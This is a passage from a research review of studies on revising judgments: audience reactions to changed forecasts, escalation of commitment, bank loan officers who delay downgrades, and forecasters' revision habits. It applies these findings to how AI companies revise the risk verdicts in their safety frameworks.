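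Dorison and colleagues recruited 3,888 people for the three experiments but analysed data from only 2,620, mainly because many participants in the third experiment failed comprehension questions about the game. They report that including everyone does not change the overall results.

### Why people who correct a fact look intelligent

*The Self-presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) found that people were rewarded for backing down. Its first study examined a real competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched business ideas to venture capitalists, who sometimes replied with facts that contradicted the pitch. Coders who read the transcripts judged that 20 of the 84 had backed down on some point. The investors sent 22 entrepreneurs to the final, and the odds of getting there were 5.87 times as high for those who had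 backed down. These figures imply that 11 of the 20 who backed down (55%) reached the final, about three times the rate among the others (11 of 64, or 17%).

Entrepreneurs who backed down in the competition may have impressed the investors for other reasons. Better entrepreneurs may be readier to concede a point, and some of the 64 may never have heard a fact that called for a concession. John and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 311 online participants played the investor. A moderator pointed out that an entrepreneur had left labour costs out of his projected profits, which would be 5% lower with those costs included. Participants rated whether he should advance on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.95 if he corrected the projection and 3.45 if he insisted it was right. The correction made him seem more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against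 5.65).

How much changing position helps someone depends on which quality the audience wants. In another experiment, 186 people chose between two job candidates, one of whom had changed position in a debate when shown contrary facts. When the job was engineer, 73% chose that candidate, compared with 49% when the job was motivational speaker.

People foresee these reactions but do not seem to act on them. In one study, 198 participants imagined either changing their minds or standing firm, then predicted how others would rate them. Those who imagined changing expected higher ratings for intelligence and lower ratings for confidence than the other group did, which matches how observers react. In a final study, 816 participants took a position, read evidence against it and chose whether to change their answer, knowing that others' ratings would set their bonus. It made no difference whether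 the bonus depended on looking confident or on showing good judgment. When one person would see the answer, 56% changed it, compared with 51% when 20 people would. John and colleagues conclude that people want to avoid embarrassment. The evidence for this is thin, because a simple comparison that assumes groups of equal size would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten.

The 2019 paper by John and colleagues calls for some extra caution because Francesca Gino is one of its four authors. O'Grady (2023), in *Honesty papers retracted for data 'discrepancies'*, reported that colleagues had widened their scrutiny of Gino's work after retractions. Harvard's repository lists the 2019 paper without a retraction notice. The website Many Co-Authors publishes unchecked statements from Gino's co-authors about who gathered the data for their joint papers. All three co-authors of this paper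 replied, and according to its entry, last updated in November 2023, Gino collected the data for none of three studies. The paper reports five studies, so the entry may not cover them all. The evidence that audiences admire factual corrections still needs independent confirmation, more so than Burgeno and Joslyn's main result, which held up in three separate samples.

### Correcting an estimate and abandoning a commitment

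The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. The executive who completed the product made no false claim about it, and observers could see completing it as loyalty to a plan, even though it may have been a poor investment. The entrepreneur who defended his projection was denying an arithmetic mistake. The ratings fit this reading, since carrying on mainly improved the executive's scores for integrity and benevolence, while correcting the projection improved the entrepreneur's score for intelligence. An observer can consistently consider someone who never changes course dependable but not very intelligent.

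A pilot study by John and colleagues suggests that how people judge someone who changes an answer depends heavily on the type of claim. They asked 645 people to judge someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. In one version, the person was asked for a judgment based on evidence and then saw research pointing the other way. Those who changed their answer scored 4.72 for good judgment, compared with 3.81 for those who stood firm. In the other version, the person was asked for a personal opinion and then learned only that another participant disagreed. Those who changed their answer scored 3.74, compared with 4.60 for those who stood firm. In both versions, changing an answer made people look much less confident.

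The two versions differed in both the quality of the contrary information and the wording of the question, so either difference could explain the reversal. Under both explanations, an assessor who revises a verdict will probably be judged more favorably if they publish the evidence that prompted the change. Without that evidence, readers may think the assessor gave in to criticism.

AI companies make both factual claims and commitments, sometimes in the same document. A company that changes its risk rating from "very low" to "low" and publishes its new test results is revising a factual claim, much like the entrepreneur who corrects his projection. The thresholds in a safety framework are closer to commitments. A company that rewrites a threshold when a model gets close to it may look more like the executive who abandons a project, and readers may doubt its integrity even if the new threshold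 is better. This comparison goes beyond what Dorison and colleagues tested, because their executive had promised nothing to anyone. Breaking a promise could well damage trust more than abandoning an investment does.

Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish between changing factual information and changing advice. The forecasters in their experiments revised snowfall predictions but gave no advice. Burgeno and Joslyn suspect that audiences may be less tolerant of changed advice, and cite research on Hurricane Katrina that linked conflicting evacuation orders to some residents' decisions not to leave. For an AI company's customers, "threshold not met" is partly advice, since it implies that they can use the model without further precautions.

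### Stating the uncertainty in advance

An assessor who expects to learn more can say from the start how uncertain the first assessment is. Some evidence suggests that this helps preserve trust when a forecast is wrong. Burgeno describes a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants used forecasts of overnight temperatures to decide whether to salt roads. Those who also saw the probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more and lost less trust when the forecasts were wrong.

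Burgeno's fourth experiment tested whether probabilities would have the same effect when forecasts changed. In it, 398 students played 130 rounds each, with forecasts based on records of a storm that hit the eastern United States in February 2017. Everyone saw a single figure for the expected snowfall, and half also saw the probability of six inches or more. Burgeno adjusted some cases to make the final probabilities reliable, so that six inches or more fell in three out of ten cases with a final forecast of 30%.

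Participants who saw the probabilities trusted the forecasts more. Their odds of giving a lower trust rating were about 20% lower than the other group's, with a margin of error from 1% to 35%. Stating the uncertainty only slightly reduced the loss of trust when forecasts were wrong. Each inch of forecast error raised the odds of a lower rating by 14% for participants who saw probabilities and by 17% for those who did not.

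Changes to the forecast slightly increased trust, and more so when participants had seen probabilities. For each inch of difference between the two forecasts, the odds of a lower trust rating fell by about 4% without probabilities and 10% with them. Because changes did not reduce trust, the experiment could not show whether probabilities soften any penalty for changing a forecast.

Burgeno offers two explanations for this reversal. Most changes were upward, and the snowfall often confirmed the trend, which may have impressed people who expected it to continue. Alternatively, participants may have taken a change as a sign that the situation was uncertain, and so been more forgiving of a later error. Larger changes tended to come with forecasts of heavier snow, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the change.

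Whether a change crosses the six-inch line may also matter. Only 21 of the 66 changes in this experiment crossed it, so most did not alter the decision that the forecast implied. The penalty was largest in the third experiment, where every change crossed the line. If this is more than coincidence, revisions are most likely to reduce trust when they move a verdict across a threshold. A company would then risk less by publishing a series of small increases in its estimate than by waiting until it has to replace "threshold not met" with "threshold met".

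Showing probabilities does not always increase trust in forecasts. Half of the participants in the first experiment also saw probabilities, and they trusted the forecasts no more than the other half did. The experiment's design made these probabilities unreliable, since heavy snow fell half the time whether the forecast gave it a 30% or a 60% chance. Burgeno suspects that this unreliability cancelled any benefit. An AI company would struggle to show that its own probabilities are reliable, because it publishes few of them and the harms it assesses are rare.

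In the fourth experiment, probabilities also led to better decisions. The penalty for wrongly opening schools was three times the cost of closing them, so it made sense to close whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. Participants who saw the probabilities distinguished more sharply between cases above and below that threshold. Changes of forecast also improved decisions, but by making participants close schools more often in general, which happened to help because most of their mistakes had been failures to close.

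An assessor who publishes a probability also has less to retract when new evidence arrives. In the worked example from the first section, a positive test raised the probability that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold from 2% to about 11%. An assessor who had published the 2% could publish the 11% without contradicting the earlier estimate, while one who had published only "threshold not met" would have to either stay silent or announce a verdict that the evidence did not yet support.

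### From school closures to AI verdicts

Almost all of these participants were students or online workers who made quick judgments for small sums. The exceptions were the venture capitalists, who took part in a competition, not an experiment. Most people also know from a lifetime of watching weather forecasts change that later ones tend to be better. Most readers of a system card lack comparable experience with AI risk assessments, so they may be quicker to take a revision as a sign of incompetence. Specialists might be slower to do so because they know how immature the tests are.

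The snow forecasters in Burgeno's experiments had nothing to gain from predicting more snow or less, so participants had no reason to suspect that a revision was self-interested. A company that assesses its own model has an interest in the result, and an audience that knows this might credit the company for raising its risk estimate but be suspicious when it lowers the estimate. The experiments also do not establish what happens over a long relationship, in which a customer or regulator can compare many assessments with later events.

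Trust ratings are also a poor guide to what regulators, investors and customers would do. An investor might think better of a company for publishing a higher risk estimate but still sell shares because the estimate makes new restrictions more likely. A regulator might respect a correction and still have to open an inquiry. In both cases, the content of the revision harms the company, whether or not audiences object to changes of mind.

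None of these experiments varied how long someone waited before changing position. The Tuesday forecast was issued that day, and the entrepreneur answered the moderator immediately. No participant learned that a forecaster had held the new evidence for two months, as an audience may discover after a company revises a verdict late. A direct test would show two groups the same revision, telling one that it came within days of the evidence and the other that it came months later. If people punish the delay heavily, an assessor who expects the evidence to come out eventually has a much stronger reason to revise early than the snow forecast experiments suggest.

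## Studies of decision makers who defend their own earlier judgments

People defend their decisions to themselves as well as to audiences. They often keep backing a decision after it starts to fail, a pattern called escalation of commitment. In experiments by Dorison and colleagues, an executive gained extra trust by doing this. Most research on escalation concerns a manager who has funded a project and must decide whether to fund it again. The closest parallel to an AI risk assessment comes from banks, where the officer who recommended a loan also rates how risky it has become.

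### Staw's investment experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw first reported the effect in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). His participants were 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, according to *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025). They played a financial executive at a company whose income was falling. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development. The other half learned that another executive had already chosen. Everyone saw five more years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Participants then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

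Participants who had picked a division and watched it fail gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division chosen at the start got between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

The comparison with people who had inherited the decision is essential because a struggling division may well deserve more money, and nobody can say what the right amount was. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt explain in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012) that researchers therefore treat the people who inherited the decision as more or less impartial, and count anything above the amount those people allocate as escalation. By that standard, responsibility for the first decision added roughly $4 million to a failing division's funding.

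### Rival explanations

Staw's explanation was self-justification. Someone who has caused a loss wants to keep believing the choice was sound, and investing more is a way of acting on that belief. Another possibility is that managers privately recognize the mistake but continue in order to save face with others.

The hope of recovering a loss could also produce this result. According to prospect theory, people who would normally avoid a gamble will often take one to escape a certain loss. The person who made the first investment feels the poor results as a loss to be won back, but a newcomer may not. Sunk costs, meaning money and effort that no later decision can recover, are another possible cause, and they can influence even people who did not incur them. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), cite an experiment in which people were more willing to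 go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

Some of the gap may not reflect bias. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas newcomers are assigned someone else's choice, and many would have chosen differently. Suppose everyone gives $12 million to a division they favoured from the start and $8 million to one they did not, and opinion is evenly split. The responsible group will average $12 million and the newcomers $10 million, even though nobody is justifying an earlier decision. Likewise, an AI company that keeps its verdict after one bad test may have had more reason than its critics to believe the verdict in the first place.

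These explanations make different predictions:

- Self-justification should distort how people judge evidence even when nobody is watching.
- Face-saving should depend on who is likely to find out.
- Hope of recovery should matter less when bad news brings no loss.
- Sunk costs should affect newcomers too, and more so as the amount already spent grows.
- A difference in initial opinions should disappear if researchers compare the responsible group only with newcomers who would have made the same choice.

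*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used standard methods from experimental economics to separate negative feedback from financial loss. People's reactions to negative feedback depended on whether it was linked to a loss and whether they had been responsible for the investment, which suggests that hope of recovery and responsibility both matter. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation, but that it could occur without them. Self-justification therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and bringing in a new decision maker will not always prevent escalation.

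### How well the original finding has held up

Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek and colleagues gave a Polish translation of his task to 425 people and analysed 365 responses, excluding people who had finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well. Whether they had chosen the division themselves made no detectable difference, even when it had failed. Only 40 people split the money equally, so the others seem to have thought about their answers.

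This is a serious failure, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The sample was 1.5 times the size of Staw's, and Białek and colleagues calculate that it gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. But Staw's central comparison uses only the people who saw their division fail. That leaves about 90 people in each group, so the difference would have to be nearer 0.4 standard deviations for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting it.

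In their replication, Białek and colleagues also left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to write a short justification of it. They did so because writing out reasons also improves memory for the information, which could be confused with an effect of responsibility. That is a sensible reason, but the omission matters for AI because people who write system cards or risk reports have published pages of reasons for their verdicts. Staw's version is therefore closer to their position than the replication is.

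Other attempts have given mixed results. Białek and colleagues mention one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that found none in marketing, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) tested only people who had chosen a division that then failed. Some participants cut its funding and others divided the money about equally, which Singer and Singer counted as no escalation. But the study had no newcomers for comparison, so an equal split could still have been more than an impartial person would have given.

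FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate the 1976 study, lists the failed Polish replication and a 2022 study with mixed results. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, published in June 2025, reports partial support. These results make it unsafe to assume that responsibility for a decision reliably produces a large bias. The effect probably exists in some settings, but $4 million out of $20 million is likely a poor guide to its usual size.

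### What responsible people do with new evidence

Staw's participants had only profit figures to work with. Real decision makers can ask for forecasts, expert advice or an analysis of what went wrong. An author defending an earlier judgment could err either in choosing which evidence to look at or in deciding how much weight to give it.

Many researchers believed that people responsible for a failing investment look for information that supports their original choice. Schultze and colleagues traced this belief mainly to a single 1987 study and found a flaw in its materials. They repeated the study with a much larger sample, then ran two further experiments with better methods. People responsible for the investment searched for information no differently from newcomers, and they did not favour supporting information.

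Participants showed the bias when they evaluated the information they had found. In the last two experiments, responsible participants rated information that favoured reinvesting more highly than newcomers did, which accounted for part of their extra spending. Schultze and colleagues think this difference between search and evaluation arises because a biased search is easy to notice and avoid. Anyone who wants to be fair can request equal amounts of information from both sides. Biased evaluation is harder to catch because people examine unwelcome evidence more closely, find more faults in it as a result, and may sincerely believe they are being rigorous.

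People can also defend their earlier judgments when they rate someone's performance. Schultze and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which participants who had chosen a job applicant later rated that person's poor work more favourably than participants who had not made the choice.

A long list of tests in an AI risk assessment is weak evidence that the company has an open mind. A company could run every test its critics want, publish all the results and still discount the unfavorable ones. A better sign is whether it holds welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. If it dismisses an alarming score because the test was unrealistic, readers can check whether it accepts a reassuring score from an equally unrealistic test. Unequal treatment doesn't prove bias, though, because some tests are worse than others.

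### Banks that were slow to admit bad loans

In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years, which let them study people doing their own jobs with real stakes. A bank sets aside money, called a provision, when it expects borrowers to default, and writes off a loan when it gives up on it. Both require admitting that earlier lending has gone badly. If executives resist admitting this because they were responsible for the lending, their departure should lead the bank to report the losses.

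Staw and colleagues found that turnover among senior managers predicted provisions and write-offs, but not the other way around, so the pattern does not seem to arise simply because banks dismiss executives after recognizing losses. It could also arise because new executives have good reason to declare losses early, while everyone will blame the previous management. They might declare too many, which would make the old executives look more biased than they were.

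Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, came closer to separating these possibilities. They studied the small and medium business division of a multinational bank in Argentina. Each borrower had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the borrower's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The rating depended partly on the officer's own judgment, such as whether the borrower's managers seemed competent and trustworthy. A downgrade could suggest that the officer had managed the account badly.

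The bank recommended that no officer keep an account for more than three years. Because the three years started at a different time for each borrower, officers could expect to hand over accounts at dates unrelated to how those borrowers were doing. Hertzberg and colleagues compared the bank's ratings before these dates with other banks' ratings of the same borrowers.

During the first two years of an officer's relationship with a borrower, the officer's ratings grew more optimistic than other banks' ratings and became worse at predicting default. Hertzberg and colleagues found that, after controlling for other banks' ratings, borrowers rated 2 at the end of the second year were no more likely to default than those rated 1. The optimism disappeared in the third year, and by the end of that year the gap in default rates between the two ratings was 28 percentage points.

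The ratings improved before anyone new took over. They also improved for accounts that stayed with the same officer throughout the third year, so the prospect of a handover was enough to improve them. Ratings that a computer produced from the borrowers' financial data, without the officers' judgment, showed no such pattern.

This timing is hard to explain by self-justification alone. If officers had convinced themselves that a borrower was sound, an approaching handover should not have changed their minds. Some may have checked their accounts more carefully before handing them over, but the simplest reading is that many already knew the bad news and reported it when they expected a successor to discover it.

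Loan officers had a career reason to delay downgrading borrowers. Hertzberg and colleagues could not observe pay, so they measured an officer's success by the size of the portfolio the bank assigned. Officers who downgraded a borrower in their third year on the account later managed 15% fewer firms. A downgrade within six months of taking over an account had no such effect, since a new officer bore little responsibility for it. The damage to an officer's career was two to four times greater when a successor reported the bad news than when the officer reported it first.

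The experiments on changed forecasts did not show whether people punish late disclosure more than an early admission. This bank did, at least when somebody else made the disclosure. Even so, if an officer is penalized for hidden bad news only when a successor finds it, hiding it is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is below about one in two, or one in four if the penalty is at the top of the range. An approaching handover raises that chance sharply.

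Two further results support the career explanation. The handover rule did not affect the ratings of the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably more settled, and the pattern was stronger among officers who had arranged more lending themselves. Hertzberg and colleagues also checked whether incoming officers invented problems to make their predecessors look bad. The results suggest they did not, because around handovers caused by the rule, incoming officers' ratings predicted default as well as outgoing officers' ratings did. This makes it somewhat less likely that exaggeration by new executives explains the California results, although executives and loan officers have different incentives.

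### Ratings that trigger intervention

In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), McNamara, Moon and Bromiley examined a bank that tried to limit escalation of commitment by intervening when a borrower's risk rating became bad enough. The bank then monitored the account more closely or gave it to a new decision maker. Both measures were meant to ensure that failing loans were judged more impartially. But lenders rated their own borrowers, and McNamara and colleagues found that they were reluctant to give a rating that would trigger intervention.

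A safeguard can fail when it depends on the judgment of the person it is meant to check. Suppose a bank brings in a new decision maker when a lender rates a borrower 4, but not 3. A lender deciding between 1 and 2 loses little by choosing the worse rating, but one deciding between 3 and 4 may lose control of the account by choosing 4 and face questions about how it got into trouble. The lender therefore has the most reason to rate a borrower too favorably where an accurate rating matters most to the bank.

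In a large set of loans, such shading would produce too many borrowers rated 3 and too few rated 4, and those rated 3 would default more often than their rating implied. Honest caution about noisy evidence could also delay downgrades, but it should do so at every step of the scale. Extra delay at the one step that triggers intervention would suggest avoidance.

The thresholds in AI safety frameworks are similar, because a company's duties depend on its own verdict about its model. Banks' experience suggests that a verdict of "threshold not met" deserves the closest scrutiny when the company's evidence places the model just below the threshold. It also shows that attaching stronger precautions to a threshold can make the verdict less reliable, even if the precautions are good.

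### Giving the next decision to someone else

If responsibility makes people cling to a decision, someone else can make the next one, as Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended. They also recommended making failure less threatening by telling competent managers that a decision had been reasonable at the time, even though it had turned out badly.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested both ideas on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Participants imagined running a division that had authorized $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had already spent $60,000 of it. The customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000, which meant an average loss of $80,000.

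Half the participants read that they had authorized the spending, and half read that a predecessor had. Within each half, some read that the decision had shown good judgment, and others read that it had shown poor judgment and could be considered a disaster. Barton and colleagues also asked participants for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the money.

| Who authorized the spending | Feedback on that decision | Chose to continue | Average lowest acceptable chance |
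|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| Participant | Poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| Predecessor | Good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| Predecessor | Poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Responsibility made almost no difference overall. Half of those who had supposedly authorized the spending chose to continue, compared with 45% of those who had taken over. Its effect depended on the feedback. People who heard that their own decision had been sensible were the most likely to continue, and those who heard that it had been poor were the least likely. Barton and colleagues therefore call their support for separating the two decisions conditional.

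The correct answer for the last column is 40%, because spending $40,000 to recover $100,000 makes sense only if the chance of success is above that. On average, the newcomers required a chance of almost exactly 40%, whichever feedback they read. The responsible participants were too willing to continue after praise and too reluctant after criticism. A new decision maker thus seems to have removed errors in both directions on average, but individual answers varied widely, and many newcomers still took the bad gamble at a 20% chance of success.

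Reassurance had the opposite effect from the one Staw and Ross intended. Responsible participants who heard that they had shown good judgment saw less risk in spending more, and spent more. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of praise, because Barton and colleagues also changed the wording of the options. The praised groups read about saving $40,000, and the criticized groups read about accepting a loss of $60,000. Prospect theory predicts that the loss wording would encourage gambling, but among responsible participants the criticized group gambled less.

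Criticizing staff whose assessments turn out wrong may help them reconsider a failure that everyone can see while making the next failure harder to discover, so companies should not simply be harsher with them. Barton's participants had all the facts in front of them and could not hide any. The Argentine loan officers, however, controlled what the bank learned, and the penalty for bad news encouraged them to withhold it.

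The evidence for changing the decision maker is also less settled than the bank studies alone suggest. The mixed result that FORRT lists for 2022 comes from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's study of this remedy.

### From loan ratings to AI verdicts

Staff who assess an AI model closely resemble the loan officers in some ways. They judge the risk of something their employer has already put into use, and some may have advised releasing it. Much of the evidence is open to interpretation, so they can choose either "very low" or "low" without saying anything plainly false. They may also know about a problem before anyone outside the company does.

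Lenders, however, eventually learn whether a loan's rating was right. The Argentine bank treated a borrower as in default after 30 days of unpaid interest, and researchers could check thousands of ratings against these defaults. They could also compare the ratings with other banks' opinions of the same borrowers. AI models rarely give such a clear sign of failure. Schultze and colleagues note that escalation usually occurs when results are disappointing but open to interpretation, and that people escalate less when further information clearly shows that a project has failed. By that reasoning, it should be easier for assessors to defend a verdict on an AI model for too long than a loan rating. But the ambiguity also gives an honest assessor more reason to wait before changing a verdict.

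Standing by a published risk assessment costs less than standing by a bad investment or loan. The students in Staw's experiment had to take money from a successful division to support a failing one, and a bank that keeps lending to a bad borrower loses more money. A company can leave an assessment unchanged for months without spending anything, though the harm comes later and falls partly on other people.

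One officer rated each borrower, whereas many people contribute to a risk report. Few of them may feel personally responsible for its conclusion, which should weaken self-justification but not the company's concern for its own reputation. A new head of safety lacks the freedom of a loan officer who has just taken over an account, because outsiders judge the company as a whole. An outside evaluator is closer to the successor the loan officers expected, but only if the company believes that the evaluator will see the evidence and be able to publish what it means.

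## Revision records of forecasters in weather, finance, geopolitics and AI

When a forecaster revises the same forecast many times, researchers can examine the revisions before anyone knows the outcome. This makes it possible to study forecasts of AI catastrophe, which nobody can yet check against outcomes in the way researchers checked loan ratings against defaults. Forecasters in several fields have left long records of their revisions.

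### A test that needs no outcome

The economist William Nordhaus set out the standard test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecaster takes in all the news as it arrives, each revision reflects only the latest news and cannot be predicted from the previous one. If a forecaster's successive revisions tend to go the same way, the earlier ones were too small.

Suppose a forecaster has put the chance of some event at 10%, and new evidence convinces her that it is 30%. Instead of announcing 30%, she closes half of the remaining gap each month, so she publishes 20%, then 25%, then 27.5%. Her revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 points. In practice more news keeps arriving and pushes some revisions up and others down, but her habit still shows on average:

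expected next revision = (1 − k) × last revision

Here k is the share of the gap she closes each time. If she closes all of it, her last revision doesn't help predict the next. If she closes half, the next revision will on average be half the size of the last and in the same direction. A negative relationship between successive revisions means she overshoots and then has to reverse direction.

The test needs many revisions, because an honest forecaster whose changes are equally likely to go up or down will move the same way three times in a row a quarter of the time. Some honest forecasts also drift in one direction most of the time. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an event that has a 1% chance each day of producing a visible sign if it is coming. Each day without a sign should lower the forecast slightly, halving the odds about every 70 days. A sign would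 raise the forecast sharply, so the changes still average zero. Someone looking only at the quiet months would see a long series of small declines and might call the forecaster slow. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe that has not happened will often show this pattern.

### Economists, rating agencies and meteorologists

Nordhaus found that the forecasters he studied generally updated too slowly in response to news, and later economists have found the same in much larger records. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) examined the average inflation forecast in a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. When that average rose by one percentage point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by about 1.2 points. A single forecaster with that record would be closing only about 45% of the gap between the old forecast and actual inflation with each revision.

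An average forecast can change slowly, however, even when no individual forecaster is slow to revise. If a piece of news reaches two forecasters in ten each month, and each revises fully on hearing it, the average will keep moving in one direction for months. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that most individual forecasters in surveys of this kind overreacted to news. A slow-moving median from a panel of AI experts is therefore poor evidence that any expert on the panel is reluctant to revise.

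Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested whether reputation explains the biases of professional interest-rate forecasters. If forecasters copy the revision habits of able colleagues to look able themselves, their errors should tend to follow the patterns typical of accurate forecasters, but the errors tended to follow those of inaccurate ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that psychological bias fitted the data better than strategy did. This counts against using Li's model to explain every record of slow revision, since professional forecasters with clients are exactly the people the model should describe.

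The reason for delay is easier to identify with credit rating agencies because they state it. They say they change a rating only when they are unlikely to have to reverse the change soon afterwards. In *Avoiding the Rating Bounce*, Löffler (2005) worked out that under such a policy, rating changes would be rare, would lag behind the borrower's actual risk, and would tend to follow one another in the same direction. Researchers had already observed all three patterns. Löffler also found that the policy can destroy more information than checking on borrowers only twice a year. Altman and Rijken (2004) reached a compatible result by comparing agencies' ratings with those from a statistical model. The agencies waited until the gap was large and then closed only part of it.

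The best-known embarrassment came in 2001, when the main agencies rated the energy company Enron as investment grade until four days before its bankruptcy. Still, the policy of avoiding reversals is defensible. Many investors must sell a bond that falls below a certain grade, and some loan contracts impose penalties at the same point, so a downgrade that is soon reversed can do lasting damage. Agencies also have a commercial motive for delay, because the companies they rate pay them. That motive should delay downgrades more than upgrades, whereas a dislike of reversals should delay both, so evidence that ratings change slowly is not enough to tell which motive is responsible.

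Meteorologists have a similar habit. In its training material, the US National Hurricane Center tells forecasters to move a storm's predicted track in small increments, because a large change followed by a return to the original track, which forecasters call the windshield-wiper effect, can damage the centre's credibility. Participants in the snow experiments did trust changed forecasts slightly less. But there is also a good statistical reason to move slowly. Computer models' predictions change from one run to the next partly because of noise, so a forecaster who followed every change would do worse than one who averaged several runs. Nordhaus's test can help show whether forecasters are only filtering out noise or also holding back real news to protect credibility. Their last change should predict their next one only if they are holding back news.

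### Why small steps are not slow steps

The largest study of how individuals revise their forecasts comes from a four-year tournament in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions, measuring how often each person revised, by how much, and how often they restated the same number. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones either confirmed their first judgment or made rare, large changes.

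Revising often and revising in small steps were somewhat separate skills. People who revised often tended to know more about the subject, be more open-minded, look at more information and become more accurate over time. People who revised in small steps tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, and their advantage came mainly from better first forecasts, which needed less correction.

Nordhaus's test is whether the direction of a forecaster's revisions is predictable, so a forecaster who moves in small steps can still pass it. Suppose one forecaster publishes 30%, 33%, 31%, 34% and 32% as minor news arrives, and another publishes 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% after a single large piece of news in the first week. Both move by a few points at a time. The first forecaster is keeping up with the news, and the past changes don't help a reader predict the next one. By the third number, though,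 a reader can tell that the second forecaster's estimates will keep rising, because that forecaster is reacting late to the first week's news. Good forecasters usually take small steps when news arrives in small pieces, but a forecaster who gets one large piece should take one large step.

This tournament also gives a reason for caution about blaming incentives when forecasters update too seldom. Its organisers asked for accuracy, and the questions ranged so widely that Atanasov thought systematic conflicts of interest hard to find. Many participants still revised their forecasts too seldom. Atanasov guessed that effort limited them, since many did not log in often enough. An AI company with a small assessment team could fall behind in the same way, even if nobody there wanted to defend the last assessment.

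### What a wish for credit does to a forecast

Reputation can distort forecasts even where no employer or client is involved. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studies people who prefer credit now to credit later. In its example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match. If the remaining games are coin flips, she has a 75% chance of winning the match, made up of a 50% chance of winning it in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third. A forecaster who backs Alice can be proved right after the second game but can't be proved wrong until after the third.

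Suppose the forecaster receives her Brier score, the squared gap between her probability and the outcome, as soon as the match is decided. If p is her honest probability, e the chance that the event happens early, and r the extra weight she puts on early credit, her best report is

report = (p + r × e) / (1 + r × e)

With r at 20%, the forecaster reports (0.75 + 0.10) / 1.10, or about 77%. Any impatience pushes the report above the 75% the forecaster believes, and a longer wait increases the gap. If the question were whether Bob will win, the same forecaster would report too low a probability, because the question could resolve early only if Bob lost.

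To see whether real forecasters do this, Hoga and Lehmann used data from Metaculus, a website whose users mostly compete for reputation points. They compared 775 questions that could be settled only on a fixed date, such as who would win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They then followed 202 active users who had forecast many questions of both kinds. When users said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% on the others. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average user would have said 32.9% on a fixed-date question and 36.4% on the other kind. Comparing each user with themselves and adjusting for the mix of topics made little difference.

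The study is observational, and Hoga and Lehmann concede that a cognitive bias about open-ended events could produce the same gap. They doubt this because the error was in the opposite direction, as their theory predicts, in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Most of the forecasts covered less than a year, and Hoga and Lehmann expect larger distortions over longer periods.

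Questions such as "Will AI automate AI research before 2030?" have this form, so forecasters who want recognition may start with estimates that are too high. As the deadline approaches without the event, they have to lower those estimates, and they will seem slow to give up an old view when the actual mistake was the original number. A company that sells a model has the opposite incentive, because a high early estimate of danger hurts it immediately.

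Christiano described a different distortion, an incentive to revise forecasts too little. In his example, Bob says in January that a recession is 75% likely, but by February he believes it is 50% likely. If he says so, he loses any credit he would get if the recession came. If he stays at 75%, he still has an even chance of looking wiser than Alice, who said 50%. When people judge him partly on each month's number, his best choice is a compromise such as 70%. Readers who know his incentives can then infer that his real estimate is below 70%.

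Mowshowitz objected that Bob is misreporting a belief that has already changed, not thinking sluggishly, and called the practice dishonest update reporting. He also thought Christiano's version was too mild. In his view, people commonly keep their first number for as long as they can defend it, and the most strategic avoid saying anything clear enough to check later. Nordhaus's test cannot distinguish slow changes in belief from slow reporting, because it uses only what people publish. The Argentine loan officers, whose ratings became more accurate when a handover approached, are better evidence that some people know more than they report.

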